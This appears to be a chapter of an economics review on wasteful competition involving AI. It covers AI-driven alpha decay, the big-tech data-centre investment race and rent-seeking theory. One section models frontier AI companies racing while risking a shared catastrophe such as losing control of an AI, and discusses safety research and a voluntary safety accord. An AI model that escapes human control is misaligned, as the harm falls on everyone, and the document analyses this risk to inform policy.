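Investors who use AI to predict prices compete over months instead of microseconds. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model what happens when many of them adopt it. Alpha is the return an investor earns beyond what the risk would justify, usually by spotting a pattern in prices before others do. Each investor who trades on a pattern moves prices and leaves less profit for the next. The time it takes for a pattern to lose half its profit is

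h = ln 2/(θ + δ),

where θ is the rate at which it would fade without AI and δ is the additional rate due to AI.

Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 per month, which gives a half-life of 58 months without AI. They put the current half-life at 18 months, with about 70 percent of institutions using AI. They calculated δ from the 18-month figure, so that figure can't be used to test the model.

They also write that each new adopter shortens the half-life at an increasing rate, but the formula implies that early adopters shorten it the most. If δ rises in proportion to adoption, the first 35 percent of institutions to adopt cut the half-life from 58 months to 27, and the next 35 percent cut it only to 18.

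A shorter half-life for mispricings hurts investment funds but not necessarily society. When a mispricing disappears sooner, the profit that funds would have made goes to the people on the other side of the trade, who get a fairer price. Falling profits alone therefore don't establish Meng and Chen's claim that investors adopt too much AI.

In the model, an institution compares the extra trading profit from AI with its cost, c, and adds a term for career concern:

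γ(φ − d).

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, d is the level of adoption the institution treats as normal, and γ measures how much its managers worry about being different. Suppose AI costs 10 and increases trading profit by 7. A manager who expects a reputation for keeping up with rivals to be worth 5 will still adopt it, and the institution will lose 3.

Meng and Chen's formula for the gap between actual adoption and the social optimum has only two terms. One is proportional to γ. The other is fragility, the harm that similar trading does by making crashes worse, which no institution pays for. Adoption is optimal if both terms are zero. The result therefore depends on the assumptions that managers care enough about following their peers, that crashes impose costs on outsiders, and that AI systems make similar errors. Without similar errors, AI trading would not amplify crashes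 in the model. The model also has only one risky asset, so investors can't move to a less crowded market.

The social optimum in the model balances accurate prices against the risk of a crash, but it leaves out what institutions spend on data and computing, which is the waste that matters in a contest. Meng and Chen claim that this spending uses up all the profit from AI, much as free entry does in Posner's example of competition for a monopoly. But they derive this from an institution that only just breaks even. Costs differ between institutions in the model, so those with lower costs should still profit.

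The evidence comes from simulated portfolios that Meng and Chen adjusted to match statistics from real filings. These portfolios became 42 percent more similar between 2013 and 2024, with a rise of 58 percent among AI users and 19 percent among other institutions. Meng and Chen acknowledge that such a simulation can show that the theory is consistent with the data, but not that AI caused the change.

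The paper's main example of fragility is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and partly recovered within minutes. The paper applies its model to the crash with an adoption rate of 70 percent, although its own timeline puts adoption below 20 percent until about 2012. The 70 percent figure seems to include all algorithmic trading, which the paper elsewhere carefully separates from AI prediction. The crash is a good example of what happens when many algorithms react alike, but it provides little evidence about AI forecasts.

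Meng and Chen give three reasons why investors who lose money by making the same predictions don't look for different ones: everyone has access to much the same data, managers feel safer with proven methods, and rivals can copy a new idea within days. The last is the least convincing, because a fund has no reason to publish a pattern that still makes money. The argument about managers may be unnecessary. The AI agents that sent nearly every job to the same server had no careers to protect, so funds that rely on the same model could make the same trades even if their managers wanted to stand out.

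## The investment race among AI companies

The companies that build AI agents also compete with each other. They buy chips and build data centres before anyone knows which of them will lead the market, and those that fall behind cannot get all their money back. In this section, capability means how much a company can achieve with its computing power, including how much its own models speed up its research.

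Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

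The 2026 figure comes mostly from the companies' own forecasts, and the 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's estimate. The totals include some spending on warehouses and offices but leave out xAI and several smaller data-centre firms, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP.

### Competing for a few dominant positions

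*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the boom as a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue. A company that invests more improves its own chances and worsens its rivals', but it ignores their loss, so together the companies invest too much. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that they invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount, or about three times if demand is less elastic. If companies invest the $755 billion forecast for 2026, these ratios would mean overinvestment of about $250 billion or $500 billion.

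Demand is elastic if a small price cut leads people to use much more of a product. A simpler model than Rungcharoenkitkul's shows why this matters. Suppose two companies build computing capacity at a cost of $1 a unit and sell all of it. If their total capacity is X billion units, users pay 20/√X dollars for each, so the companies' combined revenue is 20√X billion dollars. Their combined profit is highest, at $100 billion, when they invest $100 billion in total. But each company chooses its own capacity, and in equilibrium they invest $225 billion and earn only $75 billion. The last dollar a company invests brings it $1 in revenue, but it also lowers the market price, which costs its rival 33 cents.

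The elasticity of demand in this example is 2, meaning that a 1 percent price cut raises use by about 2 percent. The companies invest 2.25 times as much as would be best for them jointly. That ratio would be about 1.9 with an elasticity of 4, and about 3.4 with an elasticity of 4/3. When demand is less elastic, extra capacity brings in less new revenue, so a larger share of a company's gain comes from its rival.

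In *The AI Investment Cycle*, Goswami (2026) argues that heavy investment is the dominant choice for each large AI company, just as buying the tool was for each of the two consulting firms.

### Early commitment and debt

A race also makes companies invest before they know how strong demand will be. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and is equally likely to be worth 180, if demand for AI is strong, or 40, if it is weak. A company without rivals would wait to find out, build only if demand was strong, and expect to gain 40. If waiting means losing the market to a rival, the company does better to build at once, even though its expected gain is then only 10 because it has a 50% chance of losing 60.

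Debt makes that outcome worse. If the company borrowed 70 to buy chips for 100 and demand is weak, it may have to sell the chips to repay the loan. Other AI companies have the most use for these specialised chips, but they are short of money for the same reason, so chips that could still earn 60 might sell for 40. The buyer gains the 20 that the seller loses, but value is lost overall if the chips stand idle or if lenders who lost money stop financing sound projects. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that these forced sales cause larger losses when debt is higher, that larger booms end in deeper busts, and that the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely.

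Circular financing makes the companies financially dependent on each other. A chip maker might pay $10 billion for a stake in an AI company, which then spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in revenue, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its stake and a customer. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) finds that such deals make up a sizeable share of the sector's financing and expected revenue, and that companies disclose little about their terms.

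The report also uses Rungcharoenkitkul's model to estimate the sector's surplus if it spends a total of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. The surplus falls as spending rises and can become negative if AI is half as productive as expected and some of the financing unwinds. The five companies in the table would already have spent about $2.2 trillion by the end of 2027.

Even BIS publications differ on how serious the financial danger is. In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees described the risks to the economy and the financial system as moderate in *Financing the AI boom*, though they expected companies to rely more on debt. The BIS's annual report compares the boom with the canal and railway manias, the 1920s and the dotcom boom. In each case, a real breakthrough attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify, and a recession followed.

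### The case that the spending is not excessive

An investment that disappoints shareholders can still be good for everyone else. In the example with two companies, some users would have paid more than the market price, and the surplus should include what they gain.

| $ billions | Investment | Companies' profit | Users' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the companies jointly | 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
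| Two rivals | 225 | 75 | 300 | 375 |
| Best for everyone together | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

The rivals invest more than twice what would be best for them as a group, but only a little over half of what would be best for companies and users together. The last dollar invested earns its owner $1, adds 67 cents to the companies' combined revenue, and is worth $1.33 to users. The surplus estimates in the BIS annual report subtract capital spending and debt service from revenue, so they leave out this gain to users. Part of the decline they show could be a transfer to users through lower prices.

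The example favours the optimists, however, because it assumes that all capacity serves customers. If the two companies also spent their remaining $75 billion on duplicate training runs that only decided which of them led the market, the total surplus would fall back to $300 billion, and competition would have added nothing to it. The dispute depends largely on how much of the spending serves customers and how much only decides who leads. Company accounts aren't enough to determine the split, because the same chips can train models and serve customers.

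Another argument is that useful capacity outlives the companies that build it. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) compares the AI boom with the fibre-optic boom of the 1990s. Many of the companies that laid the cables failed, but the cables later carried internet traffic. Chips age much faster than cables. If chips lose 30 percent of their value each year and stand idle for three years after a bust, they keep only 34 percent of their value, whereas cables that lose 4 percent a year keep 88 percent. Buildings and power connections last longer than chips, so the argument is stronger for them.

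New technology also spreads knowledge, although it can destroy the profits of older products. Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) applies a theory by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which companies innovate too much because they ignore these lost profits. Suppose a new model costs 50 to develop and earns 80, but makes a competitor's model that earned 60 obsolete. The developer makes a profit of 30, but society spends 50 to add only 20 in value. If other researchers learn something worth 40 from the new model, the added value rises to 60 and the investment is worthwhile. The commentary argues that in the AI race, new models replace old ones before society has made full use of them.

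Outsiders bear some costs too. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity use will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. BIS reports that demand for computing power is already putting pressure on electricity prices. Higher prices partly transfer money to power producers, but generating the extra electricity uses real resources.

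*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) judges investment by whether it produces lasting cash flow after depreciation, energy costs and competition. This test suits investors but can mislead about waste, because competition that cuts prices reduces cash flow while benefiting users. Forecasts of the total benefit vary widely. According to IEEE ComSoc, AI executives predict that AI could add 10 percent to the world's GDP within years, and supporters expect savings on white-collar work to repay the investment. Storm, in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, considers the industry's growth projections unrealistic. *AI and the global economy* (2026), another BIS publication, describes the productivity gain as potentially large but uncertain and uneven.

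### What the spending implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter use the spending itself to estimate what the companies expect. In their model, the best amount of capital for the AI sector, leaving aside the chance of further breakthroughs, is

K = z · (α/(i + δ))^(1/(1−α)),

where z is productivity, α is capital's share of output, i is the return that investors require, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Capital should therefore rise in proportion to productivity. If the last dollar invested just breaks even, the spending estimated for 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

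That increase alone would add about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. If more increases of the same size follow, the gain could reach 58 points. By comparison, Wachter and Wachter cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, based on the tasks AI can do, that AI will raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

The method assumes companies invest because new capital is productive, but in a race they also invest to take revenue from one another. If Rungcharoenkitkul's lower estimate is right and the race has inflated capital by half, productivity would have to rise to only about 1.8 times its earlier level to explain the same spending. This adjustment is rough because it assumes the companies were not overinvesting before the boom.

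The companies could also be wrong. Investors in the railway manias expected large profits too, and a similar calculation based on their spending would have measured their optimism. But the companies in the table know more than outsiders do about demand for their services, and they are risking their own money on a large increase in productivity.

### When speed puts others at risk

AI companies can also compete by developing new models faster, and some of the resulting harm may fall on everyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies in the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. It uses another 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

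The companies compete over arrival dates. If company n finishes after Tₙ months, its chance of winning the commercial prize is

e^(−κTₙ) divided by the sum of e^(−κT) over all companies.

Here κ measures decisiveness. At Gan's value of 0.075, a company that finishes a year before two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time. If all three companies finish a year sooner, their chances don't change.

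A catastrophe at any company, such as losing control of an AI, destroys the value of every company. Slower development reduces this risk by giving safety research more time to progress before the most dangerous models arrive. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the later danger by about 64 percent. But slowing down also means spending more months with models that are already dangerous. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add to the risk, and none of them would want to slow down.

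A company has to decide whether another month of delay is worth it. Gan measures the benefit by the fall in cumulative hazard, where a hazard of 0.01 is roughly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If all N companies followed a common rule on how much research to do, they would gain from delay as long as a month reduced the hazard by more than d, the monthly discount rate. A company that races accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least

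N·d + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. The first term is N times d because each company bears only 1/N of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second comes from the contest, since a company that finishes sooner takes some of the others' chances of winning. With three companies, d at 0.25 percent and π at one half, the two terms are 0.75 and 7.5 percent. A racing company therefore requires a reduction of about 8.3 percent, compared with 0.25 percent under the common rule.

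The table shows what the companies choose in each case. Below, "I" stands for the "own hazard" condition, in which each company counts all the hazard its research creates.

| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, condition I | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
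| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

If the companies' combined stake is worth 100 on arrival, its expected value after the risk and discounting is 24 if they race and 79 if they follow the common rule. The difference of 55 is waste in the same sense as the consulting firms' spending, although it doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

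The common rule is less close to a halt than it looks, because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months the companies have about 2,900 times as much, so 0.06 percent of it is more than all the computing power they had at the start. That growth comes from the investment race, which Gan takes as given. If a rule on speed also led the companies to buy fewer chips, they would take longer to finish.

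### How much of the risk comes from the contest

Racing companies go faster than the common rule would allow because they want to win the prize and because they ignore most of the hazard they create. How much each reason explains depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest for the prize first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it second, when the companies already count all the hazard they create, cuts the chance only from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the gap.

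| Contest's share of the gap | 75% chance of catastrophe when racing | 25% chance of catastrophe when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A company that bears only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance of winning.

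These inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. So the 18 months under racing is an assumption, and only the 69 months under the common rule is a result. The large role of the contest also follows partly from the assumptions, because κ has to account for any speed that the other terms don't.

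The contest matters less if the danger is smaller. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and the shared hazard alone lead the companies to spend at least half their computing power on capability research. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though the chance should be higher during a full-speed race.

The common rule is also the best one for the companies, but it may not be best for society. The model leaves out the benefit to users of having better AI sooner, which favours speed, and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the companies, which favours caution.

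### Voluntary restraint and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The AI Futures Project had published proposals in August, including a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan cites both for the common industry objection that a company that slows down may lose its lead to a rival.

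The model supports that concern. If one company cuts its capability research to the level set by the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is about a quarter of the reduction that applying the rule to all three would achieve.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check its controls, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project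 optimism and police yourselves." The government was also encouraging the investment race, since Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow development, because each company still gains as much as before from finishing sooner. The accord could reduce risk by leading companies to do more safety research, but they would offset some of the benefit by also doing more capability research. If every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, capability research would rise from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the companies combined the same safety effort with a common rule. The audits could also reduce risk in ways the model leaves out, since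 it does not cover how well they would work.

### Rivals, decisiveness and information

The results of Gan's model depend heavily on decisiveness, κ. Halving κ cuts capability research from 50 to 8 percent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Doubling it raises research to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent. Adding a fourth company has the same effect as doubling κ, and having only two companies lowers the chance of catastrophe to 53 percent.

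*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of a cutoff the companies are on. A company with more resources can put more into safety as well as speed. Gan's model lacks this effect because it holds safety effort fixed.

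The two papers also differ on how rivals respond to restraint. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, small acts of restraint make rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps without winning, and make them speed up if it is smaller. A company considering a public pledge would therefore need to know how much its rivals care about being first.

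A company may keep racing even when it expects a loss, because it may expect to lose more by staying out. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a company 100 and its rivals create a 30 percent chance of one. Like the four firms that stood to lose existing business, the company expects a loss even if it stays out, in this case 30. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 35 percent, but without a catastrophe it has a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 60. Its expected loss falls to 22, so it joins.

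Better information about rivals can help or hurt. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut safety. But in a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh that Gan describes, hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace. The effect probably depends on whether companies can respond to what they learn. In a single race, they can use the information to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. In a long race, they can also use it to detect a rival that has broken an agreement.

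### Whether greater capability sharpens the race

Companies invest more when greater capability raises their potential revenue. If better models double what users will pay for any given amount of capacity, the two companies in the earlier example invest $900 billion instead of $225 billion. In both cases they invest 2.25 times what would maximize their combined profit, but the profit they lose by competing rises from $25 billion to $100 billion. Users' gain also quadruples, from $300 billion to $1.2 trillion, so a more intense investment race can leave society better off.

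The race for speed brings smaller benefits to offset the waste. AI that speeds up AI research shortens the period between Gan's two milestones, which makes companies race harder. The table is based on a fixed κ and the assumption that the chance of catastrophe is always 75 percent when companies use half their computing power for capability research.

| Months to finish at 50% research | Share companies choose when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing |
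|---|---|---|
| 36 | 33% | 66% |
| 24 | 37% | 70% |
| 18 | 50% | 75% |
| 12 | 95% | 79% |
| 9 | 95% | 77% |

A shorter period concentrates the same danger into fewer months, so each extra month with a dangerous model is riskier and delay protects the companies less. A month's lead over rivals is worth the same as before.

The race could ease if capability made leads permanent. A company whose models improved its research so much that rivals couldn't catch up might discourage them, and could then slow down. Gan's model can't capture this because each company chooses its research share once and never learns who is ahead. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies release findings late and incompletely, so a lead may last long enough to be worth pursuing but not long enough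 to make rivals give up.

Fear could also slow the companies down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can go on racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. More dangerous AI models might therefore lead to more caution, provided the companies recognise the danger. Better safety research speeds the companies up. In Gan's model, making it 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept the same pace, but they speed up, so the chance falls only to 66 percent.

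## From single contests to the welfare of an economy

The AI companies could waste hundreds of billions of dollars on their race and still leave people better off, if AI adds more than that to the economy's output. A contest lowers total welfare only if the resources it uses would have created more value elsewhere. In this section, capability means how much people can get done with the help of AI, both in making things and in competing for them. Greater capability makes a whole economy poorer only if it increases the losses from contests by more than it increases the value of production.

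### An economy of 100 workers

Suppose 90 of an economy's 100 workers each make goods worth 1, and the other 10 compete over who gets those goods, for example as lawyers on opposite sides of lawsuits. Output is 90. If those 10 made goods too, output would be 100, so the contests reduce output by 10.

AI then lets everyone do twice as much, so output rises to 180. The lawyers on both sides file twice as many arguments, and the extra arguments cancel out. The output lost to contests is now 20, which is what the ten lawyers could have made instead. But people have twice as many goods as before, and contests still take up a tenth of the workforce.

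This result depends on the number of lawyers staying at ten. Suppose that a share s of all output is open to contest, and that people change jobs until competing pays as well as producing. If L workers compete and each producer makes goods worth a, the two incomes are equal when

s · a(100 − L)/L = (1 − s) · a,

which gives L = 100s. The productivity term a cancels, so doubling it moves nobody. People move only if a larger share of output becomes open to contest.

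| | Share of output open to contest | Workers competing | Output | Income per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | 10 | 90 | 0.9 |
| After AI | 10% | 10 | 180 | 1.8 |
| After AI | 30% | 30 | 140 | 1.4 |
| After AI | 55% | 55 | 90 | 0.9 |
| After AI | 70% | 70 | 60 | 0.6 |

The share open to contest would have to rise from 10 to 55 percent to wipe out the whole gain from doubled productivity. If AI helps mainly with competing and raises productivity in making goods by only a tenth, a rise from 10 to about 18 percent is enough to leave people no better off.

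### Estimates of what is open to contest

The best-known attempt to measure such a share for a whole country is Krueger's 1974 article, which introduced the term "rent seeking". Krueger estimated that the privileges created by government controls in India in 1964 were worth 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income. Import licences made up 70 percent of the total. An Indian government committee had valued the licences at 100 to 500 percent of face value, but Krueger used 75 percent to be cautious. The total would have been 9 percent of national income at 100 percent of face value, and 36 percent at 500 percent.

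The Turkish estimate, for 1968, uses better data. For a sample covering about a tenth of imports, Krueger compared what the goods cost on arrival, including duties, with what wholesalers charged for them. The goods cost 1,443 million lira and sold for 3,568 million. Krueger allowed wholesalers a markup of 50 percent for their normal costs and attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the licences. Applied to all imports, the same calculation gives about 15 percent of national product. Allowing a markup of 100 percent would cut the estimate to about 7.5 percent.

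Both figures measure the value of the prizes, not what people spent to win them, although the two are equal in Krueger's model. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) therefore treats the 7.3 percent, which it wrongly assigns to Turkey, as an upper bound on rent seeking. If importers had behaved like two equal rivals in a lottery contest, the waste would have been half the value of the prizes. But the bound applies only to the controls Krueger counted, and the Indian total leaves out investment licences and many smaller restrictions.

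Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, also counted the full value of rents as waste, but included controls on capital, goods and labour markets as well as trade. They estimated the waste in 1980–81 at 30 to 45 percent of national product. It is hard to believe that India literally used up that much of its output in competition for rents. The estimates are good evidence that government controls can create very large prizes, but they provide little information about how much of those prizes people used up in competing for them.

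### Where talented people go

If prizes grow, the people most likely to pursue them may be those whose departure would reduce production most. Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argued that every society has enterprising people, but societies differ in whether their "rules of the game" reward these people for producing or for taking.

In ancient Rome, a man of standing could respectably get rich from land, moneylending or public office, but not from trade or industry, which he left largely to former slaves. Cicero, whom historians consider an honest governor, came home from a term in Cilicia with 2.2 million sesterces in legitimate profits, more than three times the yearly income he considered enough for luxury. Baumol suggests that these rewards help explain why Rome made so little use of technology it already had. He also says such examples are not conclusive. They come from a handful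 of societies that differed in many other ways.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, explain why rent seeking and business attract the same people. In both, someone slightly better than the rest can earn far more, so the most able choose whichever pays more. Rent seeking takes workers away from production, acts as a tax on those who still produce, and can slow growth by drawing away the best innovators.

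The effect on growth can outweigh the others. In their model, technology improves each period by a factor equal to the ability of the best entrepreneur. Suppose that factor is 1.03 a year until the most able people become rent seekers, leaving a best entrepreneur with an ability of 1.02. Growth then falls from 3 to 2 percent a year. After 35 years, the economy's technology is 29 percent below the level it would otherwise have reached, even if only a few people changed careers.

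Murphy and colleagues tested this idea by comparing countries' growth from 1970 to 1985 with the share of each country's students who chose law, a proxy for rent seeking, or engineering, a proxy for enterprise. The table shows the change in annual growth associated with a 10-percentage-point increase in each share, after adjusting for income in 1960.

| | Engineering | Law |
|---|---|---|
| All 91 countries | +0.5 points | −0.3 points (not significant) |
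| 55 countries with at least 10,000 students | +1.3 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |

The result for law became barely significant in the 55 countries with added controls for investment, schooling, government spending and revolutions. In the full sample with the same controls, neither law nor engineering had a clear effect. The paper's conclusion that lawyers are "indeed bad" for growth is too strong for these data. Lawyers also draft contracts and protect property, and countries with many engineering students tended to invest more and send more children to school, which also helps growth.

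### When taking feeds on itself

The table for the economy of 100 workers took the share open to contest as given, but that share can also depend on how many people are already competing. *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) gave this as one reason why the damage can last, since producing becomes less profitable as more people take what others produce. The other reason was that rent seeking by officials harms innovation more than it harms other activities.

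*Destructive Creativity* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2003) uses a simplified version of that model. Suppose each producer earns 100, and a taker who reaches a producer first can extort 60. If everyone produces, everyone earns 100 and nobody gains by becoming a taker. But once more than 40 percent of people are takers, producers keep less than 60 on average, so more of them become takers. The economy then settles with 60 percent of people taking, and producers and takers both earn 40.

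In this trap, everyone becomes poorer if takers get better at extortion. If they learn to extort 80 instead of 60, more people become takers until all incomes fall to 20. Higher productivity among producers raises everyone's income, including the takers'. If producers earn 110 and still lose 60, all incomes rise to 50, and if they earn more than 120, the trap disappears. If AI doubles both the producers' original earnings and the amount takers can extort, the share of takers stays at 60 percent and all incomes double to 80.

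The model describes extortion where the law is weak, and it assumes people can switch freely between the two activities. Most people can't change careers that easily, although a firm can redirect computing power from one use to the other in minutes. Nobody has shown that a rich country is near such a tipping point.

### Automation and zero-sum work

Adair Turner (2018), a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, predicts in *Capitalism in the age of robots* a shift towards competition even without weak laws or growing privileges. He imagines 100 farmers who become twice as productive, so that 50 can grow all the food. Of the other 50, 25 become criminals and 25 become police who protect the farmers from them. Everyone still works, but people have no more to eat than before.

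Turner sees a milder form of this in much legal work, tax planning, advertising, financial trading and political campaigning, where one side's effort largely cancels the other's. Automation should reduce jobs in farming or cleaning, because people's demand for more food or clean rooms is limited, but it need not reduce jobs in litigation. If software finds every relevant precedent in a second, lawyers can research each case more thoroughly, and the outcome still depends on who does it better. Turner therefore expects an ever-growing share of human work to be zero-sum.

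Contest theory supports only part of this. Turner is right that effort has no natural limit, but spending does. In a lottery contest, two equal sides would spend the same amount after research became cheaper, as the consulting firms did. Lawyers' total income then grows only if there is more to fight over or if the contest changes in some other way, such as by becoming more decisive.

Even so, Turner's forecast about jobs could come true without contests using up a larger part of what the economy can produce. If machines let 10 people make what 90 made before, and 10 still work as lawyers, the share of jobs devoted to contests rises from a tenth to half. The other 80 people may have more leisure or find new work that others value.

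Others think the trend is avoidable. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The Zero-Sum Economy*, a shorter version of Turner's argument, cites the management writers Hamel and Zanini, who believe productivity could soar if companies removed unnecessary management jobs. Some economists expect more competitive markets to have a similar effect. Turner accepts that reforms could reduce this work but doubts they would eliminate it, because people will keep competing for status and for things that growth cannot make more plentiful, such as homes in the best locations.

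Turner also concedes that many of these activities are partly useful, and that a society with competing political ideas is better than one without them. This makes the theory hard to test, because it provides no way to measure how much of an advertiser's or a lawyer's work is zero-sum.

### What GDP counts

National accounts record what people pay for but not whether the payment was part of a contest, so they don't resolve this question. In Turner's farming example, GDP rises by the cost of the police, although nobody is better off than when there was no crime.

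How a contest appears in GDP depends on who pays. If two families each pay a tutor 25 to prepare a child for the same school place, GDP includes the 50 as household consumption, even if the lessons teach nothing useful. When the two consulting firms pay staff 50 to write proposals, GDP does not change, because wages rise by 50 and profits fall by 50. The accounts therefore do not record that the staff could have made something else worth 50. Spending on a data centre adds to GDP as investment, except for any imported equipment. The overinvestment of $250 billion or more that the Bank for International Settlements' model implies for 2026 would therefore raise measured GDP in the year companies spend it.

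Spending on a contest uses up work and materials, even though the money becomes somebody's income. The consultants' staff keep their 50 in wages, but the hours they spent on the proposals are gone. If the staff would otherwise have had no work, the loss is smaller, because those hours had less value elsewhere.

Suppliers' profits, like the exchanges' profits in the speed races, are not part of the waste. If an AI company pays 100 for chips that cost 40 to make and uses them only to keep up with a rival, the waste is 40.

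A contest can waste a large share of the value at stake and still hardly affect the wider economy. Even if trading firms used up all of the roughly $5 billion a year at stake in latency arbitrage, the loss would be less than 0.01% of world output.

In a passage that FT Alphaville quotes, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculates that AI-related growth in social media, digital advertising, and spending on cyber attack and defence could add as much as 2 percent to GDP while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent. Acemoglu calls the calculation illustrative, and it relies on a study of the harm done by social media.

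Critics object to that step. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that Acemoglu gives no evidence that AI's harms will resemble those of social media, or that harmful new tasks will outweigh good ones. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) adds that people seem to use image generators because they enjoy them, not because they have to keep up with friends who use them. Both objections are fair, since the calculation shows only that GDP and welfare can move in opposite directions, not that AI will cause this.

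### Savings on search and bargaining

AI agents could also free far more resources than contests waste. A large part of ordinary work consists of finding suppliers, comparing offers and agreeing terms. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect agents to make this much cheaper, which would bring real markets closer to the theoretical ideal in which people find and complete every trade that benefits both sides. Agents that compare more products can also force sellers to cut prices, which creates value when it leads to additional purchases.

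Suppose 20 of the 90 producers in the economy of 100 workers spend their time on search and bargaining, leaving 70 to make goods. If agents halve this work and the ten people they free start making goods, output rises by a seventh. Contests would have to double in size, drawing away ten more workers, to cancel the gain.

Some of the savings may not materialise, because an agent can misunderstand what its user wants. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which people look for a partner, and AI copies of them can search an unlimited population of other copies. When a good match depends on enough different qualities, even small errors in the copies add up, and a person does better by meeting just two people directly. The model suggests that agents will save more on standard purchases than on choices such as whom to hire or marry.

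Bargaining could also get worse, because owners can choose how stubborn their agents are. Suppose a deal is worth 100 and each side tells its agent to refuse anything below 60. Either instruction alone would secure at least 60 against a flexible opponent, but together they rule out a deal and destroy the whole 100. Owners can set this kind of preference much more precisely in an agent than in a human negotiator. Hadfield and Koh describe this "race to the bottom" as a dangerous possibility, not a forecast. The flagship models that found efficient deals in Liang and Xu's experiment had no instructions to hold out like this.

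Easier search also brings congestion, as it did with job applications. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* models a content market in which the harm depends on how much the volume of AI content bothers readers. The simulations are not evidence of how sensitive real readers are, because Zhang and Zhang chose the settings so that some but not all human creators would survive.

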